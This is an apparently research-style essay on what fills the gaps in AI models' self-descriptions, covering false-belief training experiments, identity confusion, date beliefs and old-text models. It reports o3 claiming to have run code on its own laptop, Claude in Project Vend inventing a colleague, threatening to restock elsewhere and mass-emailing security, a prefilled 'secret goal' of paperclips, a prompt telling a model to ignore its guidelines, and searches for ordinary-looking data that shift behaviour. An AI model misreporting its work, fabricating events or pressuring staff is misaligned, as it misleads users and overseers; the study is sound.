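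*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment that separates the facts from beliefs about one persona. The researchers wrote about 20,000 documents stating that Qwen3, a model from Alibaba, holds a particular false belief. In one set, it denies that lipoic acid helps a certain enzyme work. The documents also stated the truth, so a model that learned from them had both the correct fact and the claim about Qwen3's mistake. After training on them, Qwen3-32B made the mistake more often when the system prompt called it Qwen than when the prompt called it Claude.

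The effect was much weaker for mistakes that could harm users, such as one about when a toxic gas forms. It disappeared when the researchers put the documents in the conversation instead of training the model on them. They consider the result negative overall because they had thought a much stronger effect was plausible. They also note that the model may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate Qwen. Even so, comparing the two names is a good design, because a general change in the model's beliefs about chemistry would have appeared under both.

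### An invented example: "Do you learn from me as we talk?"

The assistant in this example and its answers are invented. Its specification describes a helpful AI and doesn't mention learning. In fact, the model can use anything the user has said earlier in the conversation, but its parameters stay fixed and it keeps nothing after the conversation ends. Many people believe that chatbots get smarter with every chat. The developer wants users to think that the assistant learns nothing from them at all, because this sounds better for privacy. The developer has never written this down or trained the model to answer questions about whether it learns, but the people who grade its replies on other subjects know what the developer wants.

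We write 20 wordings of the question, draw 20 samples for each, and sort the 400 answers into three kinds. The table shows the count of each kind and its probability under each hypothesis.

| Answer | Count | Actual world | Shared belief | Developer's intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only within this conversation | 150 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Yes, lastingly | 180 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| No, not at all | 70 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
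| **Log-likelihood** | | −433.3 | −418.0 | −566.9 |

The probabilities are an extra assumption. The Reality Principle makes "only within this conversation" true of the persona, but it doesn't imply that a model influenced by the facts will give that answer half the time. In a real test, the probabilities should come from separate evidence, such as a survey of what people believe about chatbots.

The log-likelihood of a hypothesis is the natural logarithm of the probability that it gives to the 400 answers in the order they came. If n₁, n₂ and n₃ are the counts and p₁, p₂ and p₃ the hypothesis's probabilities, and the answers are independent, then:

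log-likelihood = n₁ ln p₁ + n₂ ln p₂ + n₃ ln p₃

A value closer to zero is better. The developer's intention scores badly because it predicts far too many flat denials. Shared belief scores 15.3 better than the actual world. Both give "no" the same probability, so the whole difference comes from "yes, lastingly" appearing 30 more times than "only within this conversation", which gives 30 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.3) = 15.3, or odds of about 4.5 million to 1 in favor of shared belief.

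Suppose that three of the wordings resembled "Are you getting smarter every time we chat?" and that all 60 answers to them were "yes, lastingly". Without these wordings, 120 answers are "yes, lastingly" and 150 are "only within this conversation", and the same calculation gives odds of 4.5 million to 1 in favour of the *actual world*. Three wordings can reverse the result because the formula treats their 60 answers as 60 separate pieces of evidence. But the answers to each wording are all influenced by it, so they aren't independent.

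*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) sets out a standard correction from survey statistics. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between groups, which here are the wordings. With m answers per wording:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

If the other 17 wordings all have the same underlying rate of "yes, lastingly", ρ for that answer is about 0.216, and the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.216 = 5.1. The 400 answers then contain roughly as much information as 78 independent ones. Dividing the log-likelihood gap by 5.1 reduces it to 3.0, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. The correction can be as large in real data. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts and found ρ to be 0.258, so its 2,400 answers were equivalent to about 407 independent ones.

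*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns that using the reduced sample size in a likelihood is only a rough approximation. It recommends a *beta-binomial* model, in which each wording has its own rate of "yes", and these rates vary around an average, s. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the two parameters of the beta distribution that describes this variation:

α = s(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ and β = (1 − s)(1 − ρ) ÷ ρ

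If one wording gets "yes, lastingly" 20 times out of 20 and the answers are independent, the run favours shared belief over the actual world by (0.5 ÷ 0.3)²⁰, or about 27,000 to 1. In the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.216, the same run has a probability of about 1.5% under shared belief and 0.16% under the actual world, so it favours shared belief by only about 9 to 1. Adding wordings is therefore better than drawing more samples for each one. With 400 wordings and one sample each, the design effect would be 1.

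Even a ratio of 20 to 1 wouldn't show what caused the answers, so we would next change the backgrounds. The developer could switch on a memory that saves notes for later conversations, without mentioning it in the system prompt. "Yes, lastingly" would then be the correct answer. If that answer became more common only after the prompt mentioned the memory, the change would come from the context, not from self-knowledge. To test shared belief, we could train a copy of the model on more articles by people who think chatbots learn nothing from their users. To test intention, the developer could give the graders a different aim and have them grade another copy's replies on the same other subjects.

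### Results that mislead

Even a well-designed test can confuse a background with something else, such as an answer the developer trained in directly, in which case there was no gap to fill. Šekrst searched for the phrase "as an AI language model" in OLMo 2's training text and in the Pile, an older corpus. The phrase never appeared in the Pile's 383 billion tokens and appeared 0.28 times per billion tokens in a stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. In the sample dialogues used for post-training, it appeared about 2,664 times per billion. When a model trained on such dialogues denies being conscious in those words, the denial is weak evidence of what most people believe and no evidence about consciousness. Most companies don't publish their training text, so outsiders usually can't check for this.

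Trained answers can also spread to questions that weren't in the training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) found that only 220 of the roughly 940,000 prompts used to train Tülu 3 were about the model's identity. Those 220 were enough to make it sometimes answer that its maker, Ai2, had also created other companies' models.

A leading prompt can also change the answer. The finished OLMo 2 assistant answered no in 23 of 25 samples when asked simply whether it was conscious, but yes in 19 of 25 when the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. Removing the markers that show whose turn it is to speak cut the share of replies in which the assistant referred to itself as an AI from 33.8% to 5.2%. Šekrst's models have at most 1.4 billion parameters, and a large commercial assistant may answer more consistently. But a tester who uses only one format can't tell whether an answer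 comes from the persona or the format.

Forcing a choice can produce an answer the model wouldn't otherwise have given. When Šekrst required a single word with no hedging, denials fell from 23 to 15 and nine samples claimed consciousness. *GYROval* (2026) reviews studies of forced choice and finds conflicting results on the direction of its effect. In one study, models' choices looked close to random after the researchers corrected for the order and labels of the options. In another, cultural differences in the answers became clearer once models could reply freely.

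Restricting answers to one word does little harm in some cases. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name one member of each of 95 categories, with eight fresh conversations per question. The models said "oak" 94% of the time when asked for a tree in one word, and 95% of the time without the restriction. But the restriction may matter more when an assistant is asked for its favourite season, because, unlike the tree question, this one may have no real answer. A test of gaps should therefore include versions that allow free replies and make it easy to say that there is no answer.

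Finally, the answers may not reflect any of the three backgrounds. If an assistant names all four seasons about equally often, the simplest explanation is that nothing has settled the answer, and the specification at most permits each one. Even a stable answer may not show which background is at work. In Parikh's study, Claude Fable 5 chose gouda as its cheese and mango as its fruit in all eight conversations, while most other models chose cheddar and apple. *Forty Questions* (2026) uses such repeated departures from other models' answers to identify the model behind an online service. Because these departures are peculiar to one model, neither the facts nor widely shared beliefs explain them well.

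Agreement between models can also mislead. When Parikh asked models for any word at all, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", although it ranked only 113th by frequency in ordinary text among the 122 words they gave. The models also agreed with one another more than people do in 18 of the 20 categories with human data. In the models whose training stages Parikh could compare, training on sample dialogues produced the largest shift towards the common answers. Several assistants may therefore give the same answer about themselves because they had similar post-training, even if few people believe it.

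## Assistants that claim a body, a laptop or another company's name

False answers are especially useful for distinguishing the three things that might fill an assistant's gaps. The facts and the developer's intentions explain equally well why an assistant correctly says who made it, but neither explains why it would claim to own a laptop, since it owns nothing and its developer presumably doesn't want users to think otherwise. The most plausible remaining source is what people have written. But people write about themselves, about AI systems and about imaginary robots, and each kind of writing would lead to different false answers.

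### Ancestors, a laptop and a navy blazer

Marks and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar. It replied that "our ancestors" evolved to seek sugar out and that "our bodies" still treat it as precious. If the facts filled the gap, we would expect "their" or "your", since a language model has neither ancestors nor a body. We would expect the same from Anthropic's intentions, because it presents Claude as an AI. The Mutual Belief Principle also leads to "their" or "your", as long as Claude's being an AI is among the primary truths, because hardly anyone believes that an AI would have ancestors. "Our" fits only what human writers take for granted about themselves, and that default applies to Claude only if we leave out the specification's statement that it is an AI.

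Marks and colleagues argue that the model sometimes portrays the Assistant as literally human because it builds the Assistant out of personas from its pretraining corpus, many of them human. A simpler explanation is that the model was imitating popular science, where "our ancestors" is a stock phrase. The same answer also uses "your brain" and "humans". Human writers mix these forms too, so the mixture doesn't rule out a human persona, but it suggests the wording follows the habits of the genre more than any view of who is speaking.

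Other assistants show a similar gap between what they say about themselves explicitly and how they phrase things. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (Karami, Lutz and colleagues, 2026) reports that in preliminary tests of older GPT models, direct questions about inner states often produced disclaimers, such as that the model doesn't have feelings the way humans do. The paper still found plenty of human-like wording elsewhere, and its examples of references to a body include a reply that begins "I see". Few users would take that as a claim to have eyes. If Sonnet 4.5 denied having ancestors when asked directly after the sugar answer, we would have good reason to read "our ancestors" as a turn of phrase too.

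Habits of phrasing are a less convincing explanation for an assistant's claim to have a laptop. Chowdhury and colleagues reported in 2025 that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, outside the chat. According to Marks and colleagues, who cite the finding, o3 also described mistakes it had supposedly made while using the computer by hand, such as miscopying a number that ran onto a second line of the screen.

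These are specific claims about events, and a user might rely on them. If the facts filled the gap, o3 would report running only code it had run with its tools, and OpenAI has no evident reason to want people to believe that o3 has a laptop. Shared beliefs about programmers explain the claims much better, since programmers do test code on laptops and miscopy numbers. Training could still explain part of the behaviour. If graders preferred answers that looked checked, o3 might have learned to say that it had run the code. But graders had no reason to prefer answers that mentioned a MacBook, so that detail more likely comes from the corpus.

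One false claim can also lead to the next. Once o3 has written that it ran the code outside the chat, that claim is part of the context, and the model has to continue a text in which somebody ran the code. Such a text would normally include a computer and a person who can misread the screen.

The same thing may have happened over a longer period in Anthropic's *Project Vend*, a trial in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. On 31 March 2025 Claude referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the trial, but no such person existed. When a real employee pointed this out, Claude threatened to restock some other way. During these exchanges, which went on overnight, it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon, in person to sign the first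 contract.

The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer with a red tie", as quoted by Marks and colleagues. When staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Then it noticed that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting that never took place, in which the security team explained that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was a real person. Afterwards it stopped claiming to be a person.

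The system prompt left little doubt that the shopkeeper had no body. It called the shopkeeper "a digital agent" and said that people at Andon Labs could do physical tasks for it. If we treat those statements as primary truths, all three principles predict that it can't deliver anything or wear a tie. But the prompt also called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a home office, which would suit a human shopkeeper. After the model added a contract signed in person, the text described someone with a body, and common beliefs about business people explain the blazer.

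Shared beliefs about people therefore explain the shopkeeper's clothes, but not why the model stopped treating itself as a "digital agent". Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode. It notes that the set-up was partly deceptive, because Anthropic had told the model it was using email when it was really using Slack, a workplace messaging service.

### How typical such claims are

These incidents show what assistants can write, but they are weak evidence of how often assistants claim a body, because people share replies that are strange and have no reason to share ordinary ones. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (2025) includes examples from news articles and social media. In one, Meta AI mentions a portable air conditioner that it "never ended up using". In another, Inflection's chatbot Pi describes regretting one's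 words as "part of being human".

In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) measured how often four models from 2024 showed human-like behaviour: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Another copy of Gemini played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each model. The opening messages invited human-like answers, for example by asking what the assistant had most enjoyed doing as a child. Three models, including one of the four tested, then labelled the replies for 13 kinds of human-like behaviour. For a fourteenth kind, the researchers simply counted words such as "I".

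Validating the user's feelings was one of only two human-like behaviors that appeared in more than half of the messages from all four models. Some replies did claim a body or a personal history. One assistant, asked how it copes with uncomfortable situations, recommended arriving early at parties and said it steps outside for a few minutes when things get overwhelming. But even when the questions were designed to invite such claims, the typical human-like reply was sympathetic.

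The study also suggests that short tests miss many of these claims. Most of the behaviours first appeared more often in a later reply than in the opening one, and one human-like reply made another more likely in the next turn. This fits the shopkeeper's drift from an imaginary colleague to an imaginary blazer, although the study's conversations lasted only five turns and the shopkeeper ran its shop for a month.

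### A secret goal of making paperclips

Some false answers have nothing to do with human speakers. One is Claude Opus 4's paperclip answer. The user asked the model what made it different from other AI assistants, and Marks and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning. Developers call this *prefilling*, and the model has to continue the text as though the words were its own. The model named paperclips as its goal, reasoned that nobody could detect the goal unless it raised the subject, and then gave the user an ordinary answer about trying to be helpful.

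The prefilled text ended with "my secret goal of", which had to be followed by the name of a goal, so the model could not easily continue with a denial. In effect, the researchers had added a primary truth, that the assistant had a secret goal, and the model only had to fill in which goal it was.

The paperclips, however, came from the model. If it had used a default about humans, we would expect a goal that people hide, such as taking a colleague's job or leaving a spouse. Almost nobody secretly wants to make paperclips, but a machine that turns everything it can reach into them is a common character in stories and thought experiments about AI takeover. The paperclip answer therefore makes sense only for an AI, unlike the sugar answer, which would fit a human.

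None of the three principles, in its plain form, predicts this answer. Under the Reality Principle, we ask what goal Claude would have if it really had a secret one. That would most likely be something its training rewarded by accident, such as impressing graders, and an interest in paperclips is unlikely to have arisen that way. The intention principle doesn't yield a goal, since Anthropic didn't want Claude to have a secret one. Shared beliefs don't predict the answer either, because people don't commonly believe that today's assistants secretly want paperclips.

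The answer fits a genre convention, just as Lewis's dragon Scrulch breathes fire because dragons in such stories do. A model can learn from stories what an AI with a secret goal usually wants, even if its training data contains no claim that real assistants want it. The model may have been joking, but a joke about an AI's secret goal would rely on the same convention.

Marks and colleagues add that assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and make as many paperclips as possible, so the association probably doesn't depend on one prefilled phrase. It would still be useful to prefill the same words for a human character. The user's question should vary too, because the original mentioned "other AI assistants", which indicated that the character was an AI. If human characters also gave making paperclips as their secret goal, the convention would be about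 secret goals in general and not about AI.

### Naming the wrong maker

A more common error is for an assistant to name the wrong company as its maker. The Reality Principle and the intention principle agree in this case, because developers want their models to name the right company and usually train them to do so. For Kimi, an assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both predict "Moonshot AI". The Mutual Belief Principle predicts the same if the name Kimi is among the primary truths, since people who know of Kimi know who makes it. But if all we know is that an AI assistant is speaking, many people would guess that it is the most famous assistant. A wrong name is therefore most likely where training on the right name was weak or absent.

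The best-known case in 2024 was Spark, a model from the Chinese company iFlytek that had appeared to say OpenAI developed it. In *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) asked each of 27 models up to 77 questions. They questioned models from English-speaking countries in Chinese, and models from Chinese-speaking countries in English, in case developers had trained the right answer in only one language. Seven models (25.93%) misdescribed their identity, most often by naming the wrong creator. By then Spark answered every question about its identity correctly.

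Li and colleagues stopped questioning a model after its first mistake, so their figure is the share of models that failed at least once and doesn't measure how often each one failed. The sample also included three versions of GPT-2, which was released in 2019, before ChatGPT.

In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) measured how often each of 16 newer models gave a false identity under pressure. They wrote 12 prompts, three with images, and held ten conversations per prompt, omitting the image prompts for text-only models. If a model avoided the question, another model asked up to three increasingly direct follow-up questions. A third model then judged whether the assistant had given its correct identity, a false one stated directly, a false one that was hedged or role-played, or none.

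The rate of direct false claims ranged from 0% for Grok-4.1-fast to 82% for MiniMax-M2.5. When models named another developer, they most often named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The table shows the number of direct false claims in ten conversations for four of the prompts. Numbers in brackets also include hedged and role-played claims where these raise the total.

| What the user asked | Qwen3.5-Plus | Kimi-K2.5 | GLM-4.5 | GPT-5.4 Nano |
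|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model it is, so that the user can sort out a subscription | 1 | 3 | 8 | 0 |
| Which organization a film detective should point at as its maker | 0 (10) | 0 (8) | 1 (10) | 0 |
| To decode and answer a logical formula about the company that built it | 10 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
| After a poem about itself, who it really is and who created it, without false details | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

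The prompts differ in how misleading they are. The detective prompt is a request for a film scene, and a model that names OpenAI there may only be writing the scene. The subscription prompt is long-winded, but a real user might send something like it, and GLM-4.5 still gave a false identity in eight out of ten conversations. Krishna and Jain acknowledge that their judge did not always distinguish direct from indirect claims consistently, and people did not label the final answers. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the differences between models are too large for labelling errors to explain.

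The rate of direct false claims was much lower in newer versions from the same company. It fell from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Krishna and Jain suspect that better training on identity caused the drop, but they haven't confirmed it. If they are right, the developers filled the gap by adding the answer to the specification, as iFlytek apparently had with Spark.

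Models make fewer errors when asked plain questions. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 190 models with no system prompt. Each model answered eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", five times in each of eight languages. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but only about 8% of all answers were wrong. A minority of models produced most of the errors, since the median model gave a wrong name in less than 1% of its answers. Most of the wrong names were ChatGPT or Claude.

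Models that have learned their maker's name can still make up other things about themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four reasoning models named the wrong model family in only 4 of 320 trials. Three of those errors came from o3, the model that claimed to have a MacBook. It still usually named its family correctly, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it on its name but not on whether it owned a computer.

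### Learning the name from another assistant

When an assistant gives another company's name, many people suspect that its developer trained it on the output of that company's assistant, which is called *distillation*. A distilled model should give one wrong name consistently. If the model instead picked up the name from assistants' conversations on the web, the name should vary with the language, since different assistants are prominent in different languages.

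Kimi's wrong answers about its name fit the distillation explanation. When three versions of Kimi K2 gave a wrong name in the test of 190 models, the name was Claude between 95% and 100% of the time. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, another LessWrong post, cites a report by Anthropic that Moonshot AI had distilled millions of exchanges with Claude. But a commenter on the post objected that a developer could replace "Claude" with its own model's name before training.

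Claude's own errors more closely match what is on the web. *Some models don't identify with their official name* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked in Chinese, called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. In the larger test, Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only in Chinese. Li and colleagues cite an older case in which Google's Gemini-Pro, also in Chinese, said it was Baidu's Wenxin. *Who do LLMs self identify as* suggests that an assistant writing in Chinese is more likely to be DeepSeek, so a model unsure of its name may guess one that is typical for the language. This resembles following a genre convention, except that the pattern comes from conversations in which other assistants gave their names truthfully, rather than from earlier stories.

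Developers may also train the right name more thoroughly in some languages than in others, so the language pattern isn't a perfect test. Qwen2.5 models often gave the wrong name in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, their developer's own language. The error rate can also depend on which company hosts the model. Opus 4.8 gave wrong names more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

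Li and colleagues compared how often confused models and the models they claimed to be used each part of speech. They found clear differences and concluded that the errors were hallucinations, not the result of copying. This is good evidence that the confused models weren't just other companies' products under a new label. But it doesn't rule out distillation, because a model could learn a name from a small amount of another assistant's output and still write quite differently. Calling the errors hallucinations also doesn't explain why the same few names keep appearing.

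The newer Kimi K3 shows that a model can call itself Claude without talking like Claude. On 17 July 2026, researchers asked it directly who it was ten times, and four times it said it was Claude. Three days later it said Kimi every time, probably because Moonshot AI had changed something. The researchers also gave models a reason to lie and counted phrases like "I want to be direct with you", which appeared in 88% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's replies and 11% of Kimi K3's. Telling Kimi K3 that it was Claude made no difference. GLM 5.2, from another Chinese company, called itself GLM in all ten runs, although users had reported it calling itself Claude. When the researchers told it that it was Claude, the share of its replies containing these phrases rose from 12% to 42%.

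The researchers chose these phrases by hand, so the comparison is exploratory, but it suggests that Kimi K3 had picked up Claude's name without this part of Claude's style, and that GLM 5.2 had learned some of Claude's style even though it called itself GLM by default. A wrong name is therefore weak evidence that a model has another assistant's character. However, the wrong name can appear in a model's reasoning as well as in its final wording. *Some models don't identify with their official name* quotes DeepSeek V3's written reasoning before one of its answers: "As ChatGPT, I should respond accordingly."

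## What year an assistant takes it to be

A developer can train an assistant once to give the right company name, but the right date changes every day. The model's training ends months before most people use it. The year is therefore a gap in the persona unless the system prompt, a search tool or the user supplies the date, and each possible background fills that gap differently.

Suppose a model's pretraining corpus ends in December 2023, the developer releases the model in mid-2024, and in March 2026 a user asks it what year it is. If the actual world fills the gap, the answer is 2026. The model can't get that year from its parameters, but general facts about assistants would bring its guess closer. If assistants typically come out six months after their training data ends and stay in use for two years, the middle of their period of use is mid-2025, so 2025 is a better guess than 2023.

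The writers in the corpus share no belief about the current year, because each believed it was the year in which he or she was writing. So the Mutual Belief Principle leaves the year open, like the distance to the edge of the sea in the flat-earth tale. It gives 2023 only if the relevant community is the people who wrote last. The developer presumably wants the assistant to give the real date or say that it can't know. An answer of 2023 or earlier therefore matches neither the facts nor the developer's wishes, and probably comes from the text in the corpus.

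### The year that assistants give

Google's Gemini models have given some of the best-known wrong answers. According to Storyboard18, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release, and it insisted that the year was still 2024. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model's pretraining data ended in 2024 and that the model had no internet connection at first. It accused Karpathy of trickery and accepted the date only after it went online.

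The same model can give different years in different products. In *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer app but gave the date as May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Another user explained that the app gives the model tools, such as search, for looking up the date.

But search doesn't always help. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, the blogger jefftk quotes Gemini's reasoning that a mention of a second Trump term, in material from 2026, "screams alternate reality or satire". When jefftk asked which language models were the most advanced, Gemini found GPT-5.2 in its search results and treated it as a speculative future model. Gemini had the facts in its context but interpreted them assuming the year was 2024.

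These reports show that such mistakes happen, but not how often. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) measured this carefully, though mostly on models far smaller than Gemini. They asked OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters for the current year in ten ways, such as asking for the year and the weekday of Valentine's Day. The pretraining data ended in December 2023. After pretraining alone, the smaller model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the larger model's averaged 2016. Each model's most likely year had a probability of only about 6%. After training on sample dialogues, both models answered 2023 every time, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%.

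The base models' scattered answers are what we would expect if the corpus contains no shared belief about the date. But those models had learned roughly where their text ended, as a second test showed. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave them the words "In [year] there" and compared the probabilities of the next verb. A model that continues "In 1960 there" with "was" is writing as though 1960 is past. The year implied by tense is:

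the first year y for which P(was or were | "In y there") < P(is, are or will | "In y there")

Across 13 base models, this year was on average only 0.85 years from the end of the pretraining data. For the small OLMo 2 it was 2023, which is exactly right, but the same model's direct answers averaged 2011. A model can therefore learn one year from the grammar of its corpus and another from the answers people write to questions.

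To find out why the dialogues changed the stated year, van Adrichem and colleagues retrained the small model on altered versions of them. In some versions, they added or subtracted a fixed number of years from every number that could be a date. They also named a year in the system prompt of a model trained on dialogues with such a prompt. The table gives results for five of the eight years they aimed at.

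| Year aimed at | Stated year, altered dialogues | Year by tense, altered dialogues | Stated year, system prompt | Year by tense, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 | 1988 | 2022 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 | 2029 | 2029 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 | 2058 | 2030 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 | 2223 | 2023 |

The models trained on altered dialogues all had the same pretraining corpus and the same real date, so the change in the year they stated must come from the dialogues. The researchers altered both the years mentioned in passing and a few examples that state the current year, so it is less clear which of these caused the change. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model still gave a consistent answer, but it was 2021, with an average probability of only 19%. Learning to answer questions apparently makes the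 model settle on one year, and the years in the dialogues influence which one.

The obvious way to give an assistant the right date is to put it in the system prompt, as Meta does with Llama 3. In the experiment, the model trained with such prompts stated the exact year it was given for 94.6% of 351 target years between 1900 and 2250, but the year implied by its use of tense matched in only 1.7% of cases. In Qwen3.5-27B, a newer and larger model, the figures were 100% and 53%. Adding the date to the specification fills the gap for direct questions, but other parts of the model's writing can still follow the old date.

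The corpus may also lack a single, definite end date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs in some models, possibly from separate stages of training. It also notes that assistants can state a cutoff that is too early while making up events from long after it. One possible reason for the early cutoffs is that people keep writing about a year long after it ends, so the corpus contains relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff.

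### Models trained only on old text

In the flat-earth tale, the community's beliefs differ from ours but the earth is the same. Developers can create a similar situation by training a model only on old text. A user in 2026 can then talk to a program that runs on modern computers but was trained on text written by people who had never seen one.

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also built a "modern twin" with the same architecture but trained on today's web. Comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the community whose writing a model learned from, although old books also contain many more transcription errors than web pages.

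*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model with an earlier cutoff. Its corpus of 54 billion tokens covers 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's libraries, and the rest includes parliamentary debates and Old Bailey trial records. The researchers removed later additions, such as library stamps and web addresses, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

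Post-training was harder, because sample dialogues from a modern assistant would bring in modern ways of speaking. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues therefore built every reply from a passage written before 1914. Apart from a short list of words such as "the" and "this", a reply could use only words from its passage, with small changes of form allowed. Any number also had to appear in the passage. Claude wrote the questions for the first 1,000 replies. The researchers then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write questions, which gave them a second set of 287,860 question-and-reply pairs.

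To check whether the model respected its cutoff, they collected 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Their first test measures how improbable the model finds the description of an event and its year:

surprise in bits per byte = −ln P(description and year) ÷ (ln 2 × length in bytes)

For the base version of TypewriterLM, the average was 1.235 bits per byte for events up to the cutoff and 1.604 for later ones. Over a 100-byte description, the difference adds up to about 37 bits, which makes the description of a typical later event more than 100 billion times less probable than that of an earlier one. An ordinary modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, showed no such rise, so the later descriptions aren't simply harder to predict.

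The second test measured each model's knowledge of 1,744 of the events. To pass, an answer had to give the right year and a correct detail that wasn't in the question. The version of TypewriterLM trained on the larger set of dialogues passed for 6.2% of events before its cutoff and 0.1% of events after it. Without the year requirement, the figures were 20.3% and 0.6%. Leakage was low, but the model also recalled little about its own period. Levine and colleagues' talkie is a more demanding test because its conversational version recalled much more about earlier events. On the looser standard, it passed for 53.3% of them and only 0.9% of later ones.

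Some later facts got through. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin D. Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion version knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but it missed some documents. Later text can also get in through modern introductions or footnotes in old books, or through wrong dates in library records.

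TypewriterLM generated a statement that Czechoslovakia had become a republic in 1918. Luo and colleagues traced the statement to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a serial that began in 1882. The library's date for a serial can be the year it started, so volumes from after 1913 passed the filter. An early version of the model also generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably because the journal of the House of Representatives began in 1789. Such facts are easy to recognize as leaks, but Luo and colleagues warn that social values from after 1913 could also have leaked in and would be much harder to detect.

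Even a perfectly filtered corpus of old text doesn't establish a single current year, because its writers lived at different times. TypewriterLM's text spans two centuries, mostly the nineteenth, and its answers reflected different decades depending on the word it was asked about. It described a wheel as a disk that a locomotive turns on a track, but a coach as a covered vehicle drawn by two horses, not a railway carriage. A tester who expects the model to answer "1913" when asked for the year may therefore be assuming that the writers all believed it was the cutoff year.

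Neither Luo and colleagues nor Levine and colleagues report testing what their model says it is, or what year it gives when it isn't told the date. Both tests would be informative. In fact, each model is a computer program. But nobody in 1913 took it for granted that a machine could hold a conversation, so according to the shared beliefs of the time, whoever answers a letter or a question is a person. The developers' intentions are less clear, but Levine and colleagues introduce talkie as a way to simulate talking to someone from the past, so they might also be happy for it to say it is a person.

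Anyone running this test would also have to consider each model's post-training. After an initial round based on etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's replies, then trained it on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. After training, the smaller version wrote in lists like a modern website. If talkie called itself an AI, it might have learned this from Claude.

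TypewriterLM is better protected against that, but the smaller set of dialogues has its own bias. Fifteen of its longer conversations use verbatim speeches from Parliament as the assistant's replies. If a model trained on them claimed to be a member of Parliament, the claim could come from these few speeches rather than from the old corpus as a whole.

### Modern models that move to the nineteenth century

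A model pretrained on a modern corpus can also take on an old-fashioned persona. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an example from 2025, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, a modern model on outdated bird names. The model then took on a nineteenth-century persona, although the bird names did not specify the year and neither the actual date nor the pretraining corpus had changed.

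The persona selection model offers an explanation. An outdated bird name is evidence about the speaker, because people in the nineteenth century were more likely to use it than people are now. Suppose that the odds of a nineteenth-century speaker over a modern one start at one in a million, and that each answer is ten times as likely from the former (again, the numbers are invented). Six answers then make the odds even:

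1/1,000,000 × 10⁶ = 1

But a modern speaker who loves old bird books would give the same answers and still know the year. The training data fits this speaker and a nineteenth-century one equally well, so the result depends on which was more probable beforehand. Perhaps the corpus has many old texts that use such names without comment and few modern ones. Ye and colleagues cite work that instead attributes such side effects to ordinary learning from data or to the geometry of a model's internal activity, without any inference about a speaker.

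How far a developer can control the gaps depends partly on whether such effects are rare accidents. Ye and colleagues built an automated search for training sets of about 150 questions and answers that look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in a chosen way. One of their eight target behaviours was acting like a person from the nineteenth century or another historical period.

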